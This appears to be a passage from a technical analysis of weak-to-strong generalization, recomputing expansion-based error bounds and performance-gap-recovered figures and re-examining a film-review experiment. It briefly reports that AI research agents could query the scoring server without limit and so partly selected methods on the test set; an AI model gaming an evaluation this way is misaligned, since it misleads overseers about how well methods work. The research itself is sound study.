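Lang and colleagues note that their coefficient is below 2 only when α is below 1/3. That is true of the headline form. By our calculation the tight form stays below 2 until α reaches 1/(1 + 2c), which is 38% for c = 0.8. For c of one half or less, it is below 2 at every α that the theorem allows. (A small c is still no advantage, because it raises the rest of the bound.)

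Inconsistency can at worst raise either bound to the trivial e + α. For Theorem A.2 this happens at ρ = α − q, since the shared mistakes cannot exceed α. For Theorem B.1 it happens at ρ = 1 − α − e, when the set that must expand may be empty. With α = 20% and e = 18%, the first bound is no better than the trivial 38% once ρ reaches 20% − q. The second rises from 7% at ρ = 0 to 38% at ρ = 62%.

Theorem B.1 also counts more inconsistent examples than it needs to. The calculation already counts the examples on which the student disagrees with the weak label, so it need not count inconsistency on them as well. We can therefore replace ρ with the share of examples on which the student agrees with the weak label but is inconsistent. Computing this share requires true labels only to sort the examples by class.

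The same observation removes the ρ term from the headline form altogether. Theorem 4.1 already requires that the student disagree or be inconsistent on at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of the class. If we put this limit into the neighbour argument, the student must be both right and consistent on at least three quarters of the correctly labelled examples. It follows that r ≥ 3c/4, and the accounting rule gives

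m ≤ e + α(1 − 3c/2)

with nothing added for inconsistency. For α = 20%, c = 0.8, e = 18% and ρ = 10%, the published bound is 20.7%, which is worse than the rule itself. Without the redundant term it is 14%, and the tight form gives 12%.

On unlabelled examples the coefficient is 1 + α/(1 − 2α), which is always above 1. The 1 is needed because the student may be wrong at every inconsistent example, and α/(1 − 2α) covers the corrections that those examples no longer force. At α = 20% the coefficient is 1.33.

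Lang and colleagues also allow the unlabelled examples to expand by a factor c₁ to the correctly labelled ones and c₂ to the wrongly labelled ones. Their coefficient is then 1 + α/(k − 2α), where k is the smaller factor divided by the larger and must be above 2α. An earlier line of their proof gives a smaller coefficient, 1 + c₂α/(c₁ − (c₁ + c₂)α). With c₁ = 0.4, c₂ = 0.8 and α = 20%, the first coefficient is 3 and the second is 2.

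### Consistency on average

Lang and colleagues also allow consistency on average, because they note that students improve on their supervisors without adversarial training. Under this average condition, ρ is at most γ/η, where γ is the probability that a random neighbour gets a different label and η is the share of such neighbours tolerated for each example.

Suppose γ = 2% and η = 10%, so that ρ is at most 20%. For our student with α = 20%, e = 18% and c = 0.8, the tight form adds 0.5 × 20% = 10 points, which raises the bound from 7% to 17%. With Theorem A.2's coefficient, the same ρ would add 40 points. The headline form does not cover this student, because e + ρ could be 38%, which is above that form's limit of 32%.

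Doubling η to 20% would halve the limit on ρ and lower the bound to 12% if c stayed at 0.8. But c also depends on η. With a tolerance of η, the student may give different labels across a share η of the links, and in the worst case these are the links that would have forced corrections. The theorem therefore requires what Lang and colleagues call robust expansion, which they take from work on random walks and graph partitioning. A set must still reach enough wrongly labelled examples after we remove any links that carry up to a share η of its total link weight. In this example, doubling η lowers the bound only if c stays above 0.67.

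We can work out how quickly c falls in the best-connected case, a large class in which all reviews are neighbours of one another. Any set of correctly labelled reviews has a share α of its link weight going to wrongly labelled reviews. Removing a share η of the weight can cut off η/α of them, so

c = 1 − η/α.

With α = 20%, c is 0.75 at η = 5%, 0.5 at η = 10% and zero at η = 20%. It has to be zero at η = 20% because a student that copies the rule passes the test there. 20% of the neighbours of each correctly labelled review are wrongly labelled, and the student gives a different label to exactly those.

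Suppose this class has 1,000 reviews and the student is wrong on 10, 8 that the rule had right and 2 that it had wrong. Then e = 20.6%, and γ is about 2%. The next table gives the tight form at several tolerances and compares the limit ρ ≤ γ/η with the actual ρ. The actual ρ is 1% at each tolerance, because only the 10 reviews the student gets wrong differ from most of their neighbours.

| Tolerance η | c | Limit on ρ from γ | Bound from γ | Bound from actual ρ |
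|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9 | 99% | does not apply | 7% |
| 5% | 0.75 | 40% | 31% | 14% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 20% | 29% | 24% |
| 15% | 0.25 | 13% | 34% | 33% |

The student's error is 1%, but no tolerance gives a bound below 20% if we know only γ. Markov's inequality allows for the worst-case spread of label changes, in which many reviews are just over the tolerance. It is better to sample several neighbours of each review, estimate ρ directly, and choose a small η.

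Tolerance weakens the bound less when the argument starts from the wrongly labelled reviews, as in Theorem C.2, because most of their links lead to correctly labelled ones. At η = 10%, the wrongly labelled reviews still reach 87.5% of the correctly labelled reviews. With the actual ρ, we calculate a bound of 3.2% for the same student, compared with 24% in the table.

Sparse links to wrong labels are a more serious problem for the word rule. The formal definition counts all of a set's links, including those to reviews that the rule left unlabelled. The rule labels only about 6% of reviews. If 1% of the link weight from correctly labelled reviews goes to wrongly labelled ones, c is zero for any tolerance of 1% or more. At a tolerance of 0.5%, even γ = 0.1% allows ρ to be 20%. Treating the labelled reviews as a separate population removes the links to unlabelled reviews, but a paraphrase that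 replaces "incredible" with "horrible" may still be rare.

### Class overlap

In Theorem 4.3, the class overlap μ has the same weight as ρ in the training objective. This weight, 2C/(C − 1), is 3 at C = 3 and falls towards 2 as C grows. Stronger expansion can therefore reduce a given overlap's contribution to the error bound by at most a third.

The overlap μ can change much more, because it depends on the size of the neighbourhoods. We can calculate it for two of Wei and colleagues' Gaussian clouds whose centres are six standard deviations apart. The clouds' tails always overlap slightly, so the paper defines a point's true class as its most likely class, which changes the bounds very little. The boundary between the classes is then halfway between the centres. At the basic radius, μ is the share of points within 0.5 standard deviations of this boundary; at three times that radius, it is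 the share within 1.5 standard deviations. The supervisor's error is 10% in both classes.

| | Basic radius | Three times the radius |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion factor C | 3.9 | 9.6 |
| Class overlap μ | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Term in α | 6.9% | 2.3% |
| Term in μ | 1.6% | 14.9% |
| Bound on the student's error | 8.5% | 17.2% |

The larger radius removes most of the α term, but the added overlap raises the bound by far more, to above the supervisor's error. If the centres are ten standard deviations apart, the overlap at the larger radius is only 0.02% and the bound is 2.4%. The best amount of augmentation therefore depends on how well separated the classes are.

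Lang and colleagues have no separate term for overlap. A perfect student is inconsistent near the boundary, so the overlap enters through ρ, which has the smaller coefficient. At α = 10% and c = 0.8, each point of ρ adds 0.2 points to the bound. However, ρ is larger than μ because they test consistency over neighbours, which can be twice as far away as the permitted transformations. In the Gaussian example at the basic radius, a perfect student has ρ = 2.3%, compared with μ = 0.6%. The overlap therefore adds 0.4 points to the bound, still less than the 1.6 points in Theorem 4.3.

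Lang and colleagues' theorems allow any symmetric definition of neighbours, so we could also define neighbours as similar examples of the same class. A perfect student would then have ρ = 0 whatever the overlap, but we could no longer check a student's consistency without knowing the true classes. In their experiment, they used a classifier trained on true labels to discard paraphrases that had changed class.

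### The size cutoff

The cutoff q allows for small sets with too few neighbours. Its effect depends on whether we hope the set that must expand is small or expect it to be large.

In Theorem A.2, this set consists of the shared mistakes. If they make up less than a fraction q of the data, they may all remain, which adds 2q to the bound. In Theorem C.2, the coefficient of q is 2α instead of 2 only because the theorem measures q as a share of the wrongly labelled examples.

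Wei and colleagues have some freedom in choosing q. For any β above 0 and up to C − 1, their Lemma A.7 gives

q = βα/(C − 1),

and the theorem then covers students with e + ρ up to βα. With C = 5 and α = 20%, β = 1 gives q = 5% and covers students with e + ρ up to 20%. Setting β = 2 doubles that limit to 40%, but it also doubles q to 10%, which adds another 10 points to the bound. The best choice is the smallest β that covers the student. This gives the q behind Lemma 4.2, so Theorem 4.3 needs no separate term for it.

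For any reasonable student, the set that has to expand in Theorem B.1 contains most of the class, so a moderate cutoff does not matter. As shown earlier, a cutoff of one half raises c from 0 to 1 but makes the limit on disagreement much lower. The limit falls less if only 10 of the 80 correctly labelled reviews have no wrongly labelled neighbours and the other 70 are neighbours of all 20 mislabelled ones. A cutoff of 12.5% then gives c = 1 and lowers the limit on disagreement and inconsistency only from 80% to 67.5%. The cutoff adds nothing to the bound, which is zero for a consistent student with no errors.

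For unlabelled examples, q is a minimum, because a set of mistakes smaller than q may have no labelled neighbours. The constant-expansion theorem of Cai and colleagues is much more sensitive to its cutoff. When the training and test data are the same and the supervisor's error is 20% in every component, a cutoff larger than μ adds about 13 times its size to the bound.

### Finite samples

The theorems use the population values of e and ρ, but training gives only their sample values. Since Lemma 4.2 holds for every student, we can replace e and ρ in it with upper bounds that hold with high probability.

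Wei and colleagues get these limits from the all-layer margin, which Colin Wei and Tengyu Ma introduced in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification* (2019). The ordinary margin of a classifier is the gap between its score for a label and its next-highest score. Bounds based on that gap sometimes grow exponentially with a network's depth. The all-layer margin is the smallest combined disturbance to all layers of the network that changes its prediction, with each layer's disturbance measured relative to the size of that layer's input. It is zero if the prediction is already wrong.

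For a network with weight matrices W₁ to W_p, the limit on e is roughly

(share of training examples with margin at most t) + √h · (‖W₁‖ + … + ‖W_p‖)/(t√n).

Here h is the width of the widest hidden layer, ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, n is the number of training examples, and t is any positive threshold. We have left out constants, logarithmic factors and a smaller term. The limit on ρ has the same form, but uses the smallest margin over all permitted transformations of each example. Raising t shrinks the second part, but more training examples then fall below t.

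The second part can be enormous for a large network. Suppose a network has ten layers, each with a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix that preserves the length of its input. Each matrix has a norm of about 32, and √h is also about 32, so each layer contributes about 1,000 and the sum is about 10,000. The margin in such a network can hardly exceed 2, because a disturbance of that size to the first layer can turn one input into another of the same length. With t = 1, the second part is about 10,000/√n. This is about 10 for a million training examples, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to one percentage point would take about a trillion examples. If C = 5, Lemma 4.2 then multiplies the limits on e and ρ by 1.5 and 2.5, so the total addition would be four percentage points.

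This is our own rough calculation, and the term would be smaller for a network with smaller weights. But it grows with both width and depth, and at realistic sizes it can easily exceed the other terms combined. In exchange, Wei and colleagues can guarantee that the required sample grows only polynomially with these quantities. Earlier methods that rely on neighbours within the training set need a sample that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

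Increasing the margin may still be useful in training. When Wei and colleagues supplemented their consistency penalty with a method that increases the all-layer margin, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 2.5 points on all six pairs of image datasets. They report one run for each pair.

Estimating e on a held-out sample avoids the dependence on network size. If a finished student disagrees with 18% of 10,000 new weak labels, the population value of e is within about 0.75 points of that with 95% confidence. At C = 5, this uncertainty adds only about 1.1 points to the bound in Lemma 4.2. The margin bound is still needed to describe in advance which students training will produce, because the held-out test only measures a finished student.

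Exact consistency is harder to test this way. Searching an example's transformations for a label change can prove that the student is inconsistent there, but a failed search does not prove that it is consistent. The search therefore gives a lower limit on ρ, while the bound needs an upper one. Average consistency avoids this problem because we can estimate γ by drawing one random neighbour for each held-out example. If γ is 2%, 10,000 draws determine it to within about 0.3 points. Dividing by η = 10% gives an uncertainty of about 3 points in ρ, or 1.4 points in the tight bound at α = 20% and c = 0.8. But that bound applies to one class at a time, so we need the true class of each held-out example, and with those labels we could measure the student's error directly.

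## When a bound guarantees improvement, and how much of the gap it closes

An error bound of 10% guarantees that the student improves on a supervisor with 20% error, but not on one with 8% error. To compare the theorems, we therefore have to measure each bound against the supervisor's error.

### Two measures of the gap

The share of the gap closed is

1 − m/α.

The fraction of the gap closed is 0 for a student that is as accurate as its supervisor, 1 for a perfect student, and negative for a student that is worse than its supervisor. The film-review student, with α = 20% and an actual error of 6%, closes 70% of the gap. The bound limits its error to 7%, which guarantees that it closes at least 65%.

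Experiments on language models usually report a different ratio. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, defined the performance gap recovered (PGR) by comparing the student with a ceiling, which is the same student model trained on true labels. PGR is the student's gain in accuracy over the supervisor, divided by the ceiling's gain. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same formula, and *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) writes it in terms of errors. If κ is the ceiling's error, then

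PGR = (α − m)/(α − κ).

The two measures agree when the ceiling is perfect (κ = 0). If κ = 4% in our example, the student still closes 70% of the gap to the truth, but its PGR is 14/16 = 87.5%. As long as the ceiling is better than the supervisor, PGR equals the share divided by 1 − κ/α. A student guaranteed to close a given share of the gap is therefore guaranteed at least that PGR, but a high PGR does not guarantee a high share.

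On hard tasks, PGR can be much higher than the share of the gap to perfect accuracy that the student closes. In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), the teacher, Qwen3-1.7B, solved only 4.3% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The student, the larger Qwen3-8B, reached 26.0% after training on the teacher's answers and 27.4% after training on true answers. From these figures we calculate a PGR of 94%, but the student closed only 23% of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and 100%.

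PGR also becomes unreliable when the ceiling is close to the supervisor. With α = 20% and κ = 18%, one percentage point of student error changes PGR by 50 percentage points. If the ceiling is worse than the supervisor, PGR has the wrong sign. With α still at 20%, κ = 25% and m = 22% give a PGR of 40%, although the student is worse than its supervisor. PGR can also exceed 100%, because a student trained on weak labels may beat the ceiling.

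### What within-class expansion guarantees

Without class overlap, Theorem 4.3 of Wei and colleagues gives m ≤ 2α/(C − 1), so the student closes at least

(C − 3)/(C − 1)

of the gap. This is 50% at C = 5 and 80% at C = 11. A guarantee of 90% requires C = 21. Since C cannot exceed 1/ā, where ā is the supervisor's error in its worst class, such a supervisor may be wrong on at most 4.8% of any class. The theorem can only promise to remove nearly all of the errors when there are few to begin with.

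If every class has the same error rate α and expansion reaches the cap, the guaranteed share of the gap closed is (1 − 3α)/(1 − α). This share falls from 78% at α = 10% to 50% at 20% and 14% at 30%, and reaches zero at one third.

Class overlap lowers the guarantee further. The bound is below α only if

μ < α(C − 3)/(2C),

which is 4% for C = 5 and α = 20%. Because of the cap on C, this threshold is never above α(1 − 3α)/2, and that expression is largest at α = 1/6, where it equals 1/24. If the overlap μ is more than about 4.2%, Theorem 4.3 therefore cannot show an improvement over any supervisor.

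Our tighter count gave m ≤ 2Cμ/(C − 3) for the same student. This bound guarantees that the student closes the whole gap when there is no overlap (μ = 0), but it stops guaranteeing any improvement at the same μ as the published theorem. The α term in Theorem 4.3 therefore reduces the guaranteed improvement without changing the condition for having one. With C = 5, α = 20% and μ = 1%, the published bound is 12.5%, which guarantees closing 37.5% of the gap. Our bound is 5%, which guarantees closing 75%.

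We can also approach the 5% by applying the published theorem repeatedly, with each student supervising the next. If the error does not rise in any class, the bound falls from 12.5% to 8.75%, then to 6.9%, and so on towards 5%. In general it converges to 2Cμ/(C − 3), which our count guarantees after a single round.

Cai and colleagues' label-propagation bound also guarantees that the student closes the whole gap as the overlap μ goes to zero, but it guarantees an improvement only at smaller overlaps. If training and test data are the same, C is at least 2 and the supervisor's error is α in every component, the bound on the student's error is 12μ/(1 − 2α). This is below α only if μ is below α(1 − 2α)/12, which is 1% at α = 20%. Unlike Theorem 4.3, the bound can guarantee an improvement when α is between one third and one half.

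### What relative expansion guarantees

The tight form of the correction theorem from Lang and colleagues guarantees a share that depends on how closely the student fits the weak labels. At the smallest disagreement possible for a consistent student, e = cα, the guaranteed share is exactly c. It then falls in a straight line as e rises, and the bound is below the supervisor's error only if

e < 2cα(1 − α)/(1 − α + cα).

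With α = 20% and c = 0.8, the bound guarantees that the student closes at least 80% of the gap when the disagreement e is 16%, 65% when e is 18%, and 50% when e is 20%. The guaranteed share falls by 7.5 percentage points for each additional point of disagreement and reaches zero at e = 26.7%.

In the headline form, the guaranteed share at that minimum is c/2, so it is never more than half. The headline bound reaches α when e = 3cα/2, which is 24% in this example.

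For a perfect student, e = α, and the tight form shows an improvement only if

c > (1 − α)/(2 − 3α).

The threshold is always above one half and approaches 1 as α approaches one half. The headline form requires c to be above 2/3. When α is more than one third, that form's separate limit on disagreement requires an even larger c.

The table lists the thresholds for a consistent student, with no size cutoff and equal errors in all classes. The two correction rows that give a limit on e use c = 0.8. For Theorem 4.3, C is at its cap. The conditions given above still apply to Cai and colleagues' bound.

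| Guarantee | Formula | α = 10% | α = 20% | α = 30% | α = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training (4.3): largest share | (1 − 3α)/(1 − α) | 78% | 50% | 14% | none |
| Self-training (4.3): μ must be below | α(1 − 3α)/2 | 3.5% | 4% | 1.5% | none |
| Label propagation: largest share | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Label propagation: μ must be below | α(1 − 2α)/12 | 0.7% | 1% | 1% | 0.7% |
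| Correction, tight: largest share | c | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Correction, tight: e must be below | 2cα(1 − α)/(1 − α + cα) | 14.7% | 26.7% | 35.7% | 41.7% |
| Correction, tight: c needed for a perfect student | (1 − α)/(2 − 3α) | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Correction, headline: largest share | c/2 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Correction, headline: e must be below | 3cα/2, or the theorem's own limit | 12% | 24% | 35.5% | 39% |
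| Correction, headline: c needed for a perfect student | 2/3, or more if α > 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The largest share of the gap that the tight form can guarantee to close does not depend on α, so with a relative factor of 0.8 it is the same for a poor supervisor as for a good one. But with a poor supervisor, the student's fit to the weak labels must be closer to the best possible for the guarantee to hold. At α = 10%, e can be 1.84 times its minimum of cα before the guarantee disappears, but at α = 40% it can be only 1.30 times.

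The limit on e is lower if the student is inconsistent on some examples. If the share of such examples is ρ, the factor 1 − α in the numerator becomes 1 − α − ρ. The film-review student with e = 18% could be inconsistent on up to 26% of the reviews before its bound reached the supervisor's 20%.

In the worst case, training a second student on the first student's labels does not raise the guarantee above c. If 5 of the 20 mislabelled reviews have no neighbours, the best-fitting student corrects only the other 15. Those 5 are then the only wrong labels in the second student's training data, and none of them has a correctly labelled neighbour, so the relative factor for the second round is zero.

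On reviews that the rule left unlabelled, there is no supervisor error to improve on, so the natural comparison is with a coin flip, which is wrong half the time. Without slack, the bound for unlabelled examples is (e − cα)/(c(1 − 2α)). This is below one half exactly when e < c/2, whatever the supervisor's error α. With c = 0.8, e must be below 40%.

### A vacuous bound does not predict failure

All of these guarantees are lower bounds on the improvement. A student may be much better than its supervisor even if the bound on its error is above α, as in the earlier case of a perfect student.

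One reason is that the theorem does not distinguish corrections from new mistakes. Another is that c is a worst case over the whole model class. A single student whose correctly labelled examples reach few wrong labels lowers c for every other student, even if training would never produce that student.

In their film-review experiment, Lang and colleagues found that the bound exceeded the supervisor's error, α, in one class, and the student was indeed worse than the supervisor there. They conclude that the theory can distinguish cases where correction occurs from cases where it does not. The theorem supports only half of this conclusion, because a bound below α implies correction but a bound above α is compatible with either outcome.

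To predict failure, we need a lower bound on the student's error. A simple one is

m ≥ |e − α|,

because the student and the truth cannot be closer together than their distances from the weak labels allow. For the student with α = 20%, e = 18% and c = 0.8, the error must therefore lie between 2% and 7%, so the share of the gap closed is between 65% and 90%. The inequality also shows that a student with e above 2α is always worse than its supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) goes further and proves both upper and lower bounds for classification. It attributes the main limits to the weak model and to the training objective.

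When e is below α, the simple lower bound implies that the student can close at most e/α of the gap. This case is common. Burns and colleagues found that, after ordinary training, students' agreement with their supervisors was consistently high and often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy. If a supervisor is 80% accurate and the student agrees with it on 90% of examples, the student can close at most half of the gap.

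Fitting the weak labels more closely can therefore make a student worse. Every correction bound contains e with a positive sign, but a student can only get e below cα by becoming inconsistent. With α = 20% and c = 0.8, a student with e = 8% must be inconsistent on at least half of the correctly labelled examples. Its error is at least 12%, so it closes at most 40% of the gap, whereas a consistent student with e = 16% is guaranteed to close 80%.

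The experiments by Burns and colleagues are consistent with this. When they used true labels to choose when to stop training, PGR on language tasks was 15 points higher than at the end of training. This is impractical because it requires the labels that are supposed to be missing, but it shows that overfitting to the supervisor's errors had erased part of the gain.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that, under squared error, a student can beat its supervisor without matching the ceiling, or match the ceiling without beating its supervisor. It also gives two cases with identical inputs, weak labels and trained students, but different true values. We calculate that the supervisor's squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25 in the first case, and that they are 11.25 and 8.25 in the second. The ceiling's error is 1 in both, so PGR is −44% in the first case and 29% in the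 second. No test on unlabelled data can distinguish the two cases. The expansion theorems can guarantee an improvement only because they assume something about how the true labels relate to neighbourhoods.

### Gap recovery measured on language models

In early experiments by Burns and colleagues in 2023, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when it learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. With the smallest supervisor, the median PGR was only about 25%. Adding a training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels, raised this to nearly 80%. On reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies people prefer, ordinary training recovered roughly 10% of the gap.

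PGR results from 2026 cover a wider range, partly because researchers searched much harder for good methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on preference labels from the much smaller Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then spent a combined 800 hours developing and testing their own methods, and the best method reached 0.97.

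The agents could submit predictions to the scoring server without limit, so they were partly selecting methods on the test set, and results on other tasks are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

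One of the agents' methods uses an idea similar to expansion. It scores each training example partly by how many of its neighbours in the student model's representation share its weak label, then trains only on the better-scoring half. It reached a PGR of 0.75. As with removing low-confidence labels, the expansion theorems do not establish whether such a filter should help.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report enough accuracies for us to compute both measures. They tested students on five sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations. The supervisor was the smallest model in each family, either Qwen3-0.6B (52.6% accuracy) or OLMo2-1B (43.1%). The students in the table learned from a random sample of the supervisor's labels.

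| Student | Accuracy before training | After weak labels | After true labels | Share of gap closed | PGR | PGR before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1% | 74.0% | 74.8% | 45% | 96% | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 83.8% | 85.2% | 66% | 96% | 76% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 70% | 97% | 78% |
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 46% | 85% | 72% |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 56% | 83% | 81% |

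The largest of the three Qwen students closes much more of the gap to the truth than the smallest, but PGR is nearly the same for all three because the ceiling rises with the size of the student.

A second problem, shown in the last column, is that the students were already far better than their supervisors before training on any weak labels. Those labels raised the PGR of OLMo2-13B by only two points. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure improvement from the untrained student, and by this measure random weak labels recovered only 12% of what true labels would have added. Training this student only on labels that a small network classified as reliable, using the supervisor's internal activations, raised the figure to 96% and the share of the gap to the truth from 56% to 66%. An error bound compares only the finished student with the supervisor, so it does not distinguish between what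 the student learned from weak labels and the ability it already had.

Most of these results lie outside the theorems' conditions. Both supervisors are wrong on more than a third of the questions, so Theorem 4.3 does not apply. OLMo2-1B is wrong on more than half, so the correction theorem does not apply to it either. For Qwen3-14B, the headline form could never guarantee the student's 70%. The tight form could do so only if c were at least 0.7 and the student fitted the weak labels about as well as a consistent student can. The study did not measure expansion, so we do not know whether c is that large.

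The choice of ceiling matters even more when a student has to work on new kinds of data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained reward models on weak preference labels from one dataset and tested them on others. With ANCHOR, the method with the smallest average gap, students were 0.11 points better than the ceiling on the dataset they had trained on. On other datasets, they were 5.45 points below a model trained on true labels from those datasets. A model trained on true labels from the original dataset was 5.22 points below the same ceiling, so weak labels accounted for only about 0.2 points of the students' shortfall.

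## The bounds computed on real data

We invented every value of c in the examples so far. Lang and colleagues measured c for real students trained on the word rule's labels and compared the resulting bounds with the students' errors. The experiment is small, with one dataset, one supervisor and five training runs, but it appears to be the only one that computes the value of a correction bound on real data.

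### The film-review experiment

The IMDb dataset has 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, half of them positive. The rule used in the experiment labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise leaves it unlabelled. It labels about 6% of reviews, or roughly 1,000 truly negative and 500 truly positive reviews in the test set.

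The student is a linear classifier on SentenceBERT embeddings. Lang and colleagues trained it five times, each time on a random 80% of the labelled training reviews, and used the weak labels on the remaining 20% to decide when to stop. The next table gives accuracy on the test reviews, with the student's averaged over the five runs.

| | Negative, labelled by the rule | Positive, labelled by the rule | All reviews |
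|---|---|---|---|
| Word rule | 89.5% | 67.1% | – |
| Bag-of-words student | 89.5% | 67.1% | 50.1% |
| SentenceBERT student | 95.5% | 69.1% | 81.8% |
| SentenceBERT trained on true labels | – | – | 89.4% |

The bag-of-words student matched the rule's accuracy exactly in both classes and classified every unlabelled review as negative. The SentenceBERT student removed more than half of the rule's errors on negative reviews. On positive reviews it was two points more accurate than the rule on average, but the standard deviation between runs was 4.6 points, and at least one of the five students was less accurate than the rule.

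### Measuring c with paraphrases

To measure c, Lang and colleagues generated a correctly labelled neighbour for each review that the rule got wrong. In one of their examples, the rule gives a positive label to a negative review containing the sentence "Watching it was an incredible burden".

1. A paraphrase model rewrites the review without using either of the rule's two words, so that watching the film is now just "a burden".
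2. GPT-4 rewrites a randomly chosen sentence so that it includes the correct word, which gives "a horrible burden". The rule labels this version negative.
3. The researchers discard any version that fails to get the intended label from the rule. They also discard versions whose class has changed according to a classifier trained on true labels, although that classifier is itself wrong on 10.6% of reviews.

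For each student, the estimate of c is then the share of wrongly labelled reviews whose rewritten version the student gets right, divided by the share of correctly labelled reviews that the student gets right. Lang and colleagues took the smallest ratio among the five students as c and the largest disagreement rate as e.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor error α | 11% | 33% |
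| Relative expansion factor c | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Disagreement rate e | 12% | 29% |
| Published bound | 5% | 37% |
| Largest student error, as published | 4% | 35% |
| Tight form, recomputed | 5.0% | 37.4% |
| Headline form, our calculation | 9.0% | 37.4% |

The tight form reproduces the published bounds. For negative reviews, expansion guarantees a correction rate of at least

0.848 × (0.89 − 0.12)/(0.89 − 0.848 × 0.11) = 82%,

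and the accounting rule then gives 12% + 11% − 2 × 11% × 82% = 5.0%. This would guarantee that the student closes 55% of the gap to the truth. The headline form would guarantee only 18%. For positive reviews, the guaranteed correction rate is 37%, and the bound is above the supervisor's error. It would have been below 33% if c had been above 0.56.

The two forms agree on positive film reviews because the student is guaranteed to be right on 75.1% of the correctly labelled ones, and the headline form assumes 75%. The 3c/2 in Theorem 4.1 is therefore almost exactly the largest multiple of c possible for this class.

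For reviews that the rule left unlabelled, the separate theorem gives error bounds of 37% (negative) and 33% (positive). The largest errors were 16% and 29%, respectively.

The largest error and average accuracy published for negative reviews cannot both be right as described. The largest error is given as 4%, but an average accuracy of 95.5% means an average error of 4.5%, and the largest of five values cannot be below their average. With the reported standard deviation of 1.4 points, the worst student must have had an error of at least about 5%. Lang and colleagues say they repeated the training several times while developing their bounds, so the two figures may come from different rounds. The gap between the bound and the worst error is probably smaller than the published numbers suggest, and there may be no gap.

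### Why the bound is so close to the error

In both classes the bound is within about two points of the student's error. The way c was estimated makes a close match likely, so the match is weaker support for the theory than it looks.

Suppose a student gives every wrongly labelled review the same label as its rewritten version. The share of rewritten versions it gets right is then its correction rate, r. Dividing this by v, its accuracy on the correctly labelled reviews, estimates c as r/v. With this estimate, the theorem's inequality r ≥ cv becomes an equality, and with two labels the tight form gives the student's exact error. The computed bound is therefore close to a direct measurement of the student's error, except that it tests the student on rewritten reviews instead of the originals.

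If the published e and m belong to the same student, the accounting rule gives that student's actual correction rate. For positive reviews the rate is 41%, compared with the 37% that the bound guarantees. For negative reviews the bound guarantees 82%, and the actual rate is 82% if the error is 5% or 86% if it is 4%. These rates are close to the bounds, so the students did about as well on the originals as on the rewritten versions. They may still have labelled the two members of some pairs differently, since changes in opposite directions would cancel out.

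Computing the bound requires true labels, so the bound has no practical use as a certificate. Lang and colleagues present it only as a way to test whether their assumptions hold.

### The missing consistency term

The published bounds of 5% and 37% are not complete upper bounds, because they leave out the term for inconsistent examples. Lang and colleagues dropped that term by setting ρ to zero to focus on expansion.

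For negative reviews, with α = 11% and c = 0.848, each percentage point of ρ adds 0.23 points to the bound. The bound is 7.3% at ρ = 10% and reaches the supervisor's 11% error at ρ = 26%, so it guarantees an improvement only if the student was inconsistent on less than about 26% of the negative reviews.

It is hard to say whether it was, since a single paraphrase with a different label is enough to make a review inconsistent. The first rewriting step removes the rule's word, so the rule would not label the resulting review. The student's average error on unlabelled negative reviews was 14%. If rewritten reviews are about as difficult, a noticeable share of them will get a different label from the original. The more paraphrases count as neighbours, the more reviews will have at least one neighbour with a different label. The neighbourhoods also have to be fairly wide, because each generated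 neighbour is two rewriting steps away from its original.

Assuming consistency only on average would allow for occasional odd paraphrases, but it requires robust expansion, which the experiment did not measure. Finding one correctly labelled paraphrase for each review shows only that a link exists. If such paraphrases are rare, robust expansion could be far weaker than 0.848.

### Expansion in the other direction

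Lang and colleagues also measured expansion from wrongly to correctly labelled reviews, which Theorem C.2 requires. The expansion factor b was 0.17 for negative reviews and 0.32 for positive ones. The theorem requires b to be above α/(1 − α), which is 0.12 for negative reviews and 0.49 for positive ones, so it applies only to the negative class.

The paper doesn't calculate its bound for the negative class. By our calculation, the smallest cutoff that covers a student with e = 12% is q = 24%, and the bound is then 6.3%, slightly worse than the 5.0% from the other direction. But b = 0.17 is a rough estimate because it depends on the student's repeated mistakes, and the test set had only about 20 of them. The true value could easily be below 0.12.

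For positive reviews, the failure occurs because every student made fewer new mistakes than it repeated from the rule. With two labels, e − α equals the share of new mistakes minus the share of repeated ones, and the largest e among the five students was 29%, while α was 33%. If a student is consistent, its repeated mistakes can have only its new mistakes as correctly labelled neighbours. Theorem C.2 requires a set of wrongly labelled examples to have more correctly labelled neighbours than members, so the new mistakes were too few. The same will happen for any consistent student that agrees with the supervisor more often than the true labels do, unless the set of repeated mistakes is below the cutoff. Burns and colleagues found that language models trained in the ordinary way often agree with their supervisors this much.

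Lang and colleagues point out that a different definition of neighbours might give enough expansion for the theorem to apply.

### How precisely the experiment determines c

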